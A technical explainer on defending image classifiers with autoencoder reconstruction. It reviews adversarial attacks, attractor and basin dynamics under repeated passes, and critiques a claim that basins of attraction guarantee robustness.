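# Autoencoder reconstruction as a defence for image classifiers: repeated passes, random augmentation and the robustness evidence

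## Adversarial images and the idea of cleaning them by reconstruction

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list. An adversarial image is an ordinary image with a small change calculated to make the classifier get it wrong, while a person still sees the same object. One family of defences, called purification, puts a second network, an autoencoder or similar generative model, in front of the classifier. This network rebuilds each incoming image, and the classifier receives only the rebuilt version. The rebuilding is meant to remove the attacker's change while preserving the object.

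### Images, classifiers and budgets

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write a grey-scale image as a vector x with one entry per pixel, giving its brightness from 0 to 1. A colour image has three entries per pixel. Most experiments in this field use three collections: MNIST (handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, so 784 entries), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, so 3,072 entries) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

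For an image x, the classifier computes one raw score per class, the logits Z(x), and predicts the class with the highest score. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A loss L(x, y) measures how badly the output fits the correct class y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to y. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss. An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss.

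The adversarial perturbation δ is the difference between the attacked image and the original. A perturbation budget ε caps its size, and the cap depends on how one measures size:

- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry. Image files store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every entry up or down by at most eight steps. A value of 120 may end anywhere between 112 and 128.
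- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of δ. An L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 allows a change of half the full range in one entry, or about 2.3 steps in all 3,072 at once.

Both norms only approximate what a person would notice. Carlini and Wagner rely on earlier work that found such norms reasonable approximations of perceived difference, but they add that no distance measure captures it perfectly.

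A classifier's clean accuracy is the percentage of test images it gets right without an attack, and its robust accuracy is the percentage it still gets right under a stated attack and budget. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true value, because a weak attack misses adversarial images that exist. A mathematical proof can give a lower limit, but proofs are much harder to get.

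### How attackers find the perturbation

The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign of each entry in the gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising the corresponding input entry would raise the loss. FGSM uses only these signs, and moves every input entry by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, a simple one-layer classifier misclassified 99.9% of the resulting images.

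Such small changes can have a large effect because they add up across many entries. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n entries, and the weights have average size m. Shifting each entry by ε in the harmful direction moves the score by εmn. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, this has the same effect as switching about 96 entries of average weight from fully dark to fully bright, though no single entry has visibly changed.

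Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here α is a step size smaller than the budget, and Π replaces the result with the nearest image within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

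Carlini and Wagner's attack turns the problem around. It has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that produces a class t of the attacker's choosing:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ)

The term g falls as the logit of class t overtakes all the others. The attack searches for the smallest constant c at which it works. The constant κ sets how far ahead the logit of class t must be, and images made with a larger κ fool other networks more often. Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

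Such episodes were common enough that Croce and Hein (2020) built a standard test, AutoAttack, described in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the classifier as failing on an image if any one of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. The third looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients. The mixture matters because of gradient masking, where a network's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial images still exist. This can happen by accident when a classifier is very confident, because the cross-entropy gradient then rounds to zero and ordinary PGD stalls. Under AutoAttack, 13 of 49 published non-random models had robust accuracy more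 than ten percentage points below the reported figure. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference ranking. Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum test, and a defence with unusual parts may need a specially designed attack.

The defence that has held up best under such tests is adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues define it as a minimisation with a maximisation inside:

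minimise over θ the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the classifier's parameters. In practice PGD attacks each batch of training images, and the classifier then learns from the attacked versions. Their CIFAR-10 model reached 46% robust accuracy in 2017. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives later figures from RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The most robust model has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, and the 98 models average 87.49% and 53.44%. The best ordinary classifier has a clean accuracy of 99.5%. Adversarial training therefore costs something on every ordinary image, and it means training the classifier again. A purifier can leave the classifier as it is, which is a large part of its appeal.

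### Autoencoders and the set of natural images

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns an image into an internal code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an image. One application of both is a pass, f(x) = dec(enc(x)). Training minimises the average reconstruction error over the training images, typically

‖x − f(x)‖²

A network that could copy its input would reach zero error without learning anything useful. The classic way to prevent this is a bottleneck, a code with far fewer numbers than the image has pixel values. The encoder then has to keep what varies from one training image to the next and drop the rest.

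Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, found another remedy. They damaged each training image at random, for instance by setting some of its pixels to zero, and trained the network to return the original. The error becomes ‖x − f(x̃)‖², where x̃ is the damaged copy. Copying the input no longer minimises this error, so a denoising autoencoder can do without a bottleneck. Its training task is also close to what a purifier needs to do.

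The argument that reconstruction should help against an attacker rests on the manifold hypothesis, which holds that natural images lie on or near a surface (a manifold) of far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pixel values. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) calls the hypothesis controversial but gives two observations in its favour: random pixels almost never form a meaningful image, and each natural image has close neighbours that differ from it by small changes of contrast or brightness. For MNIST images of the digit 1, which have 784 pixels, *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) puts the dimension between 8 and 11, though one of the eight methods it compares returned about 85.

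A classifier learns only from images on the manifold of natural images, so its behaviour just off the manifold is largely an accident of training. An attacker who follows the gradient will probably leave the manifold to exploit this. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) describes an early defence based on this reasoning. If an autoencoder returns the nearest natural image, it removes the part of the perturbation that points away from the manifold.

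For denoising autoencoders there is a theorem behind the picture. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, proved that after ideal training with Gaussian noise of small standard deviation σ, a pass has the form

f(x) ≈ x + σ² ∇ log p(x)

where p(x) is the density of natural images at x. The gradient of log p points towards where natural images are more common, so each pass moves the image a little that way. Repeated passes typically lead to an attractor, an image that a pass leaves unchanged and that draws in its neighbours. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a network able to represent the best solution, and vanishing noise. It also concerns density alone and makes no mention of classes. *Fortified Networks* (2018) adds that the direction may be wrong far from the manifold, where training rarely goes.

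Random noise is also easier to remove than an attacker's perturbation. If the manifold has 10 dimensions among 784, only about 1.3% of the squared length of random noise lies along it on average, and a perfect projection would remove the rest. An attacker can put much more of the perturbation along the manifold.

One of the two weak points of this defence is that the projection may land on the wrong class. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) found that common image collections look like several disconnected manifolds, roughly one per class, rather than a single manifold. An attacked photograph of a cat may lie closer to the dog manifold than to the cat manifold, or the autoencoder may project it onto the dog manifold even if the cat manifold is closer. The classifier then receives a clean, natural-looking image of a dog and cannot detect the error.

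The other weak point is that the autoencoder is itself a neural network, so it has adversarial images of its own. Gu and Rigazio ran into this problem in an early test in 2014. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, measured the effect on APE-GAN, a related purifier. Cleaning increased the average distance between their adversarial images and the originals from 4.3 to 5.8.

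### What the attacker knows

How much these weak points matter depends on what the attacker knows and targets. An unaware attack targets the classifier and ignores the purifier. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier and the design of the defence but not its trained parameters, and can train copies of the purifier to practise on. In a full-knowledge attack, the attacker knows all the parameters and targets the purifier and classifier together. Papers use the older terms "black-box" and "white-box" loosely. For example, Meng and Chen's "black-box" attacker knows every parameter of the classifier and lacks only those of the defence.

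A toy case shows how far apart the results can be. Take images of three pixels, (a, b, c). In every natural image b and c equal 0.5 and only a varies, so the natural images form a line. Images with a above 0.5 belong to class A, the others to class B. The classifier computes

s = (a − 0.5) + 4(b − 0.5)

and answers A when s is positive. The weight of 4 on b is an accident that does no harm on natural images. The autoencoder has a code of one number, enc(x) = a + 3(c − 0.5), and its decoder turns a code h into the image (h, 0.5, 0.5). It reproduces every natural image exactly, so its training loss is zero. The attacker has an L∞ budget of 0.1.

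The image (0.8, 0.5, 0.5) scores 0.3 and belongs to class A. The unaware attacker lowers a and b to get (0.7, 0.4, 0.5), which the bare classifier scores at −0.2 and classifies as B. The autoencoder resets b to 0.5, which raises the score to 0.2 and restores the correct classification. The full-knowledge attacker follows the gradient through both networks and lowers a and c instead, to get (0.7, 0.5, 0.4). The code is now 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the classifier receives (0.4, 0.5, 0.5) and the score is −0.1. The autoencoder caused this mistake, since the bare classifier would have classified the image correctly.

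In a set of ten such images, the value of a is between 0.20 and 0.38 away from the boundary at 0.5 for nine images and 0.45 away for the tenth. The unaware attack shifts the bare classifier's score by 0.5, which makes it misclassify all ten. With the autoencoder in front, the same attack shifts the score by only 0.1, and the robust accuracy is 100%. The full-knowledge attack shifts it by 0.4, and only one of the ten images is still classified correctly. Because everything here is linear, no attack within the budget can do better, so 10% is the true robust accuracy. A grey-box attacker using a separately trained copy could not rely on the same result, because natural images do not determine the weight of 3 on c, and the copy's weight might differ in size or sign.

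Adding noise to c during training would have revealed that weight immediately. With thousands of pixels, noise is much less effective at revealing such weaknesses because its effects along any one direction mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this when they trained MNIST classifiers on images with two kinds of noise. FGSM still produced error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, compared with 17.9% after adversarial training.

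Published defences have shown gaps as wide as the one in the toy case. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, re-tested a denoising network that cleans ImageNet photographs before classification. At a budget of 2/255, its accuracy was 75% under the original style of evaluation and 0% under their stronger attack.

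## Where repeated passes through an autoencoder lead

Some defences pass an image through an autoencoder repeatedly until it stops changing. The attractor classifier, for example, classifies only the image that results. Whether this helps depends on where the sequence x, f(x), f(f(x)) and so on leads, where f is the autoencoder. If the network has memorised a small set of training images, the sequence nearly always leads to one of them. The destination is harder to predict in an ordinary autoencoder, and for some starting images the sequence never settles.

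### Fixed points, attractors and cycles

A map that keeps receiving its own output is a dynamical system, and mathematics has a ready vocabulary for such systems. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2020), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, apply it to autoencoders, writing fᵏ(x) for the result of k passes:

- A fixed point is an image x* that a pass leaves unchanged, so f(x*) = x*.
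- An attractor is a fixed point with a region around it, however small, from which every start converges to x*.
- The basin of attraction of x* is the set of all starts that converge to it.
- A spurious attractor is an attractor that is not one of the training images.
- A cycle is a finite set of images that the passes visit in turn, over and over. It is stable if nearby starts converge to it.

A low reconstruction error makes an image nearly a fixed point, but not necessarily an attractor. Under the identity map f(x) = x every image is a fixed point and none attracts anything, so a perturbation stays where it is for ever. What counts is how the pass treats the neighbours of x*. For a small error e,

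f(x* + e) ≈ x* + Je

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output entry with respect to every input entry. After k passes the error is roughly Jᵏe. Along an eigenvector of J, each pass multiplies the error by the corresponding eigenvalue λ. With λ = 0.9, seven passes roughly halve the error; with λ = 1.1, seven passes roughly double it. If all eigenvalues have an absolute value below one, every sufficiently small error dies out and x* is an attractor. One eigenvalue with an absolute value above one rules this out. If the largest is exactly one, the test does not decide the matter.

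The condition describes behaviour over many passes, and a single pass can still lengthen an error. For example, a Jacobian with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, yet the first pass turns the error (0, 1) into (2, 0.5), which is about twice as long. The error doesn't become shorter than it was at the start until the fifth pass.

A map with several attractors must also stretch distances somewhere. A pass leaves the distance between two fixed points unchanged, so a map that shrinks distances near both must expand them in between. If f shrank all distances by a constant factor, the Banach fixed-point theorem would allow only one attractor, and repeated passes would converge to the same image for every input.

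### A map with two attractors

An "image" of a single number is enough to show all this. Let

f(x) = 1.5x − 0.5x³

Solving f(x) = x gives three fixed points, at −1, 0 and 1. The Jacobian here is the slope, f′(x) = 1.5 − 1.5x². The slope is 0 at −1 and 1, so both are attractors. At 0 it is 1.5, so that point repels nearby points and forms the border between the two basins.

The table shows repeated passes starting at 0.05, just to the right of the border. The last column gives the slope of the composed map fᵏ at 0.05, which is the product of the slopes of f at the inputs to the k passes. This slope is the factor by which k passes magnify a very small change to the starting point.

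| Passes | Value reached | Slope of the composed map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0500 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.0749 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.1122 | 2.23 |
| 3 | 0.1676 | 3.31 |
| 4 | 0.2490 | 4.82 |
| 5 | 0.3658 | 6.78 |
| 6 | 0.5243 | 8.81 |
| 7 | 0.7143 | 9.58 |
| 8 | 0.8892 | 7.04 |
| 9 | 0.9823 | 2.21 |
| 10 | 0.9995 | 0.12 |

Passes stretch small differences while the value is within about 0.58 of the border, and shrink them after that until the value settles. The composed slope therefore rises to about 9.6 after seven passes and then falls to about 0.12 after ten. The fall is very fast close to the attractor, because each pass turns an error e into roughly 1.5e².

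By symmetry, a start at −0.05 reaches −0.9995 after ten passes. The two starts are 0.1 apart and end almost 2 apart, because the slope of 0.12 applies only to changes too small to cross the border. With more passes, the composed map becomes flatter inside each basin and steeper at the border, where the slope is already about 58 after ten passes. Such flat regions are one source of gradient masking.

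A value that starts nearer the border also takes longer to settle. It needs about eleven more passes from 0.0005 than from 0.05, so a defence that stops after a fixed number of passes may give the classifier an image that is still between two attractors.

A starting point does not always converge to the nearest attractor. Every starting point between 0 and √3 (about 1.73) converges to 1, but 2 reaches −1 in a single pass, since 3 − 4 = −1. At √5 (about 2.24), each pass only flips the sign, so √5 and −√5 form a cycle. This cycle is unstable, and starting points beyond it diverge to infinity.

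In a space of thousands of pixels, the borders between basins are surfaces rather than points. They typically contain saddles, which are fixed points that repel in one direction and attract in all others, and all the starting points that flow into those saddles. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) maps the basins and saddles of a small Hopfield network, an older kind of memory network that stores patterns as attractors. In every cross-section it plots, the saddles lie exactly on the borders.

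### Networks that memorise their training images

The clearest evidence of attractors comes from overparameterised autoencoders, which have far more parameters than their few training images require. In *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders*, Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a ten-layer network on 100 points from a rolled-up sheet in three dimensions. They followed 1,000 evenly spaced starting points through 1,111 passes, and most ended at training points. Repeated passes through a seven-layer network trained on 100 MNIST digits took unseen digits almost exclusively to training digits. A 14-layer network trained on 20 digits turned arbitrary inputs into a training digit in one pass. Radhakrishnan and colleagues call such training images superattractors, because errors near them shrink faster than by a constant factor per pass. Errors shrink in the same way near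 −1 and 1 in the cubic example.

These tests show where repeated passes led from the chosen starting points. In the 2020 experiments, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler also checked each stored image. They trained a network with ten layers of 1,024 units on 500 ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, until the reconstruction error was at most 10⁻⁸. They then computed the Jacobian at each image and found that all its eigenvalues were below one in absolute value. Other networks stored 2,000 MNIST digits and 1,000 black-and-white CIFAR-10 images.

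This check depends on the very low training error. If one pass moves a training image by a small amount r along a direction with eigenvalue λ, the fixed point is about r/(1 − λ) away. At λ = 0.99, that distance is a hundred times the reconstruction error, so a network that reconstructs its training images well but not almost exactly may have its attractors elsewhere.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues looked for spurious attractors by running the 500-image network from 40,000 unseen photographs and 20,000 images of random noise, and found none. Zero cases in 40,000 photographs implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one in 13,000 such photographs leads to a spurious attractor. This bound does not apply to starting images chosen deliberately. Smaller networks trained on 100 CIFAR-10 images did have spurious attractors, so not all memorising autoencoders are free of them.

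The same network could often repair damaged training images, recovering the original far more often than chance even when half of the image was covered or replaced by noise. When it failed, it sometimes settled on a different training image with similar content. It is less clear how the basins divide up the space. In a two-dimensional example with six training points, they did not match the regions of nearest training points, but for the 500 photographs, the recovery rates were close to those of simply looking up the nearest training image. Jumping to the nearest training image is therefore only a fair first approximation of what such a network does to an image.

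An autoencoder can reconstruct its training images almost perfectly without storing them all as attractors. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a fixed design with 11 hidden layers on 100 CIFAR-10 images, varying the activation function and the training algorithm. All the runs they counted reconstructed the images almost perfectly, but the number of images stored as attractors ranged from 2 to 100. Deeper networks also stored more images. Of 100 MNIST digits, networks 512 units wide stored none at a depth of 1, 12 at a depth of 6 and 99 at a depth of 31. This may seem surprising, because a larger network has more ways to fit the same images without contracting around them.

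They also have a proof, for a network with one hidden layer, a single training image x of length 1 and specially chosen starting weights. After training, J has only one eigenvalue that can differ from zero:

λ = φ′(v)v / φ(v)

where φ is the activation function and v the weight that training arrives at. With two sigmoid units and all starting weights equal to one, λ is about 0.263, so x is an attractor. For common smooth activation functions, infinitely many other weights reproduce x just as exactly without making it an attractor. Attractors are therefore a product of how gradient descent picks its solution, at least in this case. No comparable proof covers the networks with hundreds of images.

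Jiang and Pehlevan (2020), in *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders*, studied two-layer autoencoders trained on several images at once, with an infinitely wide hidden layer and the sigmoid activation 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). They found that the outcome of repeated passes depends on the norm of the images, which is their distance from the all-zero image.

When inputs have small norms, the hidden units operate near zero, where the sigmoid is almost the straight line x/4 + 1/2, so the whole network behaves like a linear map plus a constant. If such a map reproduces n images, every mixture of them whose weights add up to one is also a fixed point. J therefore has the eigenvalue 1 in n − 1 directions, and the training images are not attractors. For large norms, the sigmoid flattens out and the eigenvalues are at most 1/2. Simulations agreed with both results. With ten input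 values and 2, 5 or 8 training points of norm 1, the share of eigenvalues near 1 was 10%, 40% and 70%, which equals (n − 1)/10. In wider networks with larger inputs, the largest eigenvalue fell towards 1/2.

Ordinary pixel values lie on the unfavourable side. In this model, the typical input to a hidden unit is the image's norm divided by the square root of the number of pixels. For brightness values between 0 and 1, this typical input is at most 1, and the sigmoid stays within 0.02 of the straight line up to that point. The theory does not cover the deep networks of Radhakrishnan and colleagues, most of which use other activation functions.

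Jiang and Pehlevan also measured basins of attraction by adding Gaussian noise to each training point, running 50 passes and counting how often the point came back. The network had 32 input values and a hidden layer of 10,000 units, and was trained on five points. Training points with larger norms withstood more noise, and MNIST digits rescaled to different norms behaved the same way. Part of the effect may come from scale, because increasing the norm moves the training points further apart while the noise stays the same. The test also measures recovery only from noise in random directions, so it can miss a few directions in which a basin is narrow.

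### Autoencoders trained on many images

A purifier for general use has to reproduce images it has never seen, so it cannot rely on memorising its training images. In *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025) looked for attractors in ordinary autoencoders by following the code from pass to pass instead of the image. If z is the code of an image, the next pass produces the code enc(dec(z)), and the arrows from each z to enc(dec(z)) form what they call a latent vector field. Following the code and following the image describe the same process, because a fixed code decodes to a fixed image and a fixed image encodes to a fixed code.

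They argue that common training practices favour contraction, and therefore attractors. Weight decay keeps the parameters small, a narrow code removes directions of variation, and training on noisy or partly masked images makes the network less sensitive to such changes. They trained 30 convolutional autoencoders on MNIST, CIFAR and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), with codes of 2 to 512 numbers, and compared each network's decoded attractors with the closest training images. Networks with codes of 2 to 16 numbers had attractors resembling training images and reconstructed unseen images badly. Those with larger codes reconstructed unseen images better, and their attractors were less like any single training image.

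The small-code networks thus memorise for the opposite reason to overparameterised ones, because they have too little capacity to represent the variety of images and rely on a few prototypes instead. "Memorise" also has a looser meaning here. Fumero and colleagues measure the cosine similarity between attractor and training image, which can be high for a generic, blurred digit, whereas Radhakrishnan and colleagues counted an image as recovered only if the remaining error was below 10⁻⁷.

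The attractors also change during training. For an MNIST network with a code of 128 numbers, Fumero and colleagues started repeated passes from 5,000 training images, 5,000 test images and 5,000 random codes. Early in training, all the passes led to a single attractor. The number of distinct attractors then grew, and for training and test images it levelled off when the test error did. An autoencoder that generalises well therefore has many attractors, most of which are not stored images that one could check against a list.

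Repeated passes do not always lead to a fixed point. In *Semiotics Networks Representing Perceptual Inference*, Kupeev and Nitzany (2024) trained two autoencoders with two-number codes, one on the odd MNIST digits and one on the even digits, and ran repeated passes from 2,000 random codes in each. Cycles occurred in 247 of the odd-digit network's runs (12%) and in none of the even-digit network's, so these results do not establish a rate for autoencoders in general. The other runs reached fixed points, but Kupeev and Nitzany did not compute the eigenvalues there, so it is unclear whether each point is an attractor.

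Stable cycles are easy to create on purpose. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to turn each of 389 frames of the cartoon *Steamboat Willie* into the next frame, and the last into the first. Starting from random noise, repeated passes then produced the film's frames in order. The stability test is the same as before but applies to one complete round of n passes, so the eigenvalues of the Jacobian of fⁿ must be below one in absolute value. If a purifier enters a cycle, its output depends on when the passes stop.

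### Density, and why detail disappears

For denoising autoencoders, there is a theory of where the attractors should be. The formula f(x) ≈ x + σ²∇ log p(x) holds for very small training noise, but Alain and Bengio also derive the ideal pass for noise of any size. It returns the average of all natural images that noise could have turned into x, weighted by how common each image is and how likely the noise was to produce x from it. It returns this average because that guess minimises the expected squared error.

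Suppose there are only two natural images, −1 and 1, equally common. The weighted average then works out as

f(x) = tanh(x/σ²)

With σ² = 0.1, the attractors are practically at −1 and 1, and the ideal denoiser has memorised both images. With σ² = 2/3, the slope at 0 is 1.5, as in the cubic, and the attractors move inwards to about −0.86 and 0.86. When σ² is 1 or more, the only attractor is 0, the average of the two images, which resembles neither. Training with more noise therefore merges neighbouring attractors into a blend.

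In general, for small σ, the Jacobian of the ideal pass is

J ≈ I + σ²H

where I is the identity matrix and H the matrix of second derivatives of log p. At a peak of the density, log p falls off in every direction, so all eigenvalues are below one and the peak is an attractor. In a valley between two peaks, log p rises towards both sides. The corresponding eigenvalue is above one, and the valley forms a border between basins. Along the manifold of natural images, log p hardly changes and the eigenvalues are close to one. Repeated passes should therefore pull an image onto the manifold quickly and then let it drift slowly along the manifold towards a peak.

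Alain and Bengio tested this idea on 10,000 points along a spiral in the plane. The trained network's corrections pointed towards the spiral, but they shrank to almost nothing halfway between two arms, where their direction switches from one arm to the other. An image can therefore have a low reconstruction error and still be far from the natural images. Training results varied, and the published plots show two of the most visually appealing runs. In another run, the corrections far from the spiral produced spurious peaks of density, which Alain and Bengio attributed to limited capacity or poor training. Too little noise has a similar effect, because the network is then not trained on points far from the data.

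A trained network's corrections need not follow the slope of any density. For the one-hidden-layer network in the spiral experiment, Alain and Bengio show that the correction f(x) − x is the gradient of some function only if the decoder's weights mirror the encoder's, and they got better results without that restriction. Without it, the corrections can rotate and repeated passes can cycle, which cannot happen with small uphill steps on a density. Steps that are too large can also cause cycles by overshooting, as at √5 in the cubic example. Fumero and colleagues extend the density result to other kinds of autoencoder, but they assume that a pass shrinks distances throughout a region containing all the codes of natural images. If that region is convex, it can contain at most one attractor, but their own networks had many.

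Even a perfect denoiser loses detail when the passes repeat. Suppose some feature of natural images varies around its average with standard deviation s, following a normal distribution. The ideal pass multiplies an image's deviation from the average by

s² / (s² + σ²)

The first pass gives the best possible estimate of the original from a noisy image. Each later pass corrects for noise that is no longer there, which moves the image closer to the average. A coarse feature with s = 10σ keeps 99% of its deviation from the average after one pass, 91% after ten and 37% after 100. A fine detail with s = σ keeps half after one pass and 0.1% after ten.

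Networks that memorise their training data lose the image more abruptly. The network that stored 2,000 MNIST digits reconstructed 58,000 unseen ones well in a single pass, with an average error of 0.0135, but repeated passes turned the unseen digits into training digits. Good reconstruction after one pass is therefore no evidence of where repeated passes will lead.

Experiments on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps, suggest that repeated passes through large modern networks lead to similar end states. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes repeatedly adding noise to images and removing it. With very little noise per cycle, the images collapsed into saturated patterns and simple shapes. With more noise, they became brand logos and product-page placeholders, and with still more, they became memorised training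 images. Each cycle adds fresh noise, so these end states are not strictly fixed points. In *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), cycles that began at training images, both portraits and CIFAR-10 pictures, often lost the original and moved to the basin of a different, stronger attractor.

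## The argument that basins of attraction protect images

In the supplement to their paper, Kupeev and Nitzany argue that the attractor classifier is inherently resistant to adversarial images if its training images are few and far apart. Part of the argument is a proof that holds against any attacker, even one who knows the system fully. The rest depends on the shape of the basins, which they did not measure, and on an unusual rule for assigning labels. They ran no attacks and describe such tests as ongoing work.

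### From basins to protected images

All images in a basin lead to the same attractor, so the classifier gives all of them the same label. Kupeev and Nitzany add three assumptions:

- The attacked image lies in the basin of a memorised training image.
- The classifier labels every memorised training image correctly.
- People can tell two images apart if the distance between them is T or more, so an attacker has to keep the perturbation shorter than T.

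Let X be the space of all images. The protected set R_T(X) contains an image x if x lies in the basin of some memorised training image a, and every memorised training image whose basin meets the ball of radius T around x has the same true label as a. If a is a 7, for example, the ball may reach into the basins of other training images as long as they are all 7s.

By the lemma, if x is in R_T(X) and an adversarial image x′ less than T away from x lies in the basin of a memorised training image a′, then the classifier gives x and x′ the same label. This is because x gets the label of a, and x′ gets the label of a′. By the definition of R_T(X), a and a′ have the same true label, and the classifier is assumed to label both correctly.

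The conjecture drops the condition on x′. Under it, no perturbation shorter than T can succeed against an image in R_T(X), even if the perturbed image lies outside every memorised image's basin.

To express how much of the image space this covers, Kupeev and Nitzany define the class separation index

I = |R_T(X) ∩ X′| / |X′|

where X′ is a finite set of images that an attacker might target. An index of 1 means that every target is in the protected set. They expect a high index for overparameterised autoencoders trained on a few, clearly distinct images.

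### An unchanged label

The lemma follows from its assumptions, and the effect behind it is real. Every image in a basin is surrounded by a ball, perhaps a tiny one, that lies entirely in the same basin. Repeated passes erase any perturbation within that ball. Close to an attractor, this can happen fast. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a convolutional autoencoder on ten CIFAR-10 images, and the largest eigenvalue of the Jacobian at these images ranged from 0.02 to 0.21. Even at 0.21, five passes reduce a small error along the corresponding eigenvector to about 0.04% of its original size. The attacker's knowledge makes no difference, because the lemma covers every image in the ball that lies in a memorised image's basin, however the attacker finds it.

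The lemma guarantees that the label stays the same, but that label may be wrong. A handwritten 4 in the basin of a training 9 gets the label 9, and it may keep that label under every small perturbation. Kupeev and Nitzany themselves note that a classifier that gives all MNIST digits the same label would withstand any attack. A high index therefore has to be read together with the clean accuracy. If 90% of a test set kept their labels under every allowed perturbation and the clean accuracy were 80%, the robust accuracy would be between 70% and 80%.

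The assumption that an autoencoder has memorised its training images also needs checking for each network. Kupeev and Nitzany report training errors of 0.03 to 0.04 for their own autoencoders, far above Radhakrishnan and colleagues' 10⁻⁸, and attribute them to limited computing resources. Repeated passes through these networks did return images that looked the same as the training images, but Kupeev and Nitzany give no eigenvalues. The argument would be little affected if an attractor were slightly displaced from its training image, but it would lose a basin if the attractor were missing.

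### Images that reach no memorised image

The lemma does not cover perturbed images for which the passes do not converge to a memorised training image. Kupeev and Nitzany add a rule to the classifier that detects these images, marks them as suspected attacks and assigns them random labels. They count these attacks as failed, which is how they get from the lemma to the conjecture.

This does not work under the usual scoring. With ten equally likely classes, nine in ten random labels are wrong, so the attacker usually gets the misclassification. The rule also conflicts with Kupeev and Nitzany's own definition of a successful attack as one that changes the output. If a classifier could refuse to answer, researchers could fairly count a refusal as a blocked attack, but they would also have to report how many clean images it refused.

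Such inputs exist more often than one might expect. Basins are open sets that do not overlap, and a ball is connected, so a ball that meets two basins must also contain images that belong to neither. This is true even if both basins have the same label. The border may be so thin that no image with 256 brightness steps per pixel falls exactly on it, but there are wider gaps too:

- A spurious attractor has a basin with a volume of its own. The definition of R_T(X) ignores these basins, so one of them could fill most of the ball around a "protected" image.
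- Images near a border may not have settled when the passes stop. Kupeev and Nitzany stop after 100, which increases the distance from a border only about 130 times if each pass pushes images away by a factor of 1.05.

The T-interior, a stricter set defined by Kupeev and Nitzany, avoids this problem. It contains all images whose whole ball of radius T lies in the basin of one memorised training image. The conclusion holds for these images without the random label, because every permitted perturbation leads back to the same attractor. Kupeev and Nitzany use the T-interior only to argue that the larger set R_T(X) must be big, but the T-interior is the better basis for a guarantee.

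### How large the protected share might be

Kupeev and Nitzany infer that the index is high from pictures of basins that Radhakrishnan and colleagues published, but they did not calculate it for any autoencoder. The basins in these pictures look well separated and have large interiors, and Kupeev and Nitzany assume that this is true in general. The main picture is the two-dimensional example with six training points.

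A two-dimensional drawing of a basin with a large interior is not evidence that basins in a 784-dimensional image space have one too. In a cube-shaped basin with sides of length 1, the region at least 0.05 from every face fills 0.9², or 81%, of the basin in two dimensions. In 784 dimensions it fills 0.9⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻³⁶, so almost all of the volume is close to a border. This does not prove that the index is low, because natural images are not spread evenly over their basins.

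The choice of X′ matters for the same reason. Kupeev and Nitzany introduce it as the finite set of target images that a computer can store. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels, and almost all of them look like noise, so an index over that whole set would provide very little information about handwritten digits. A test set would be a much more useful choice for X′.

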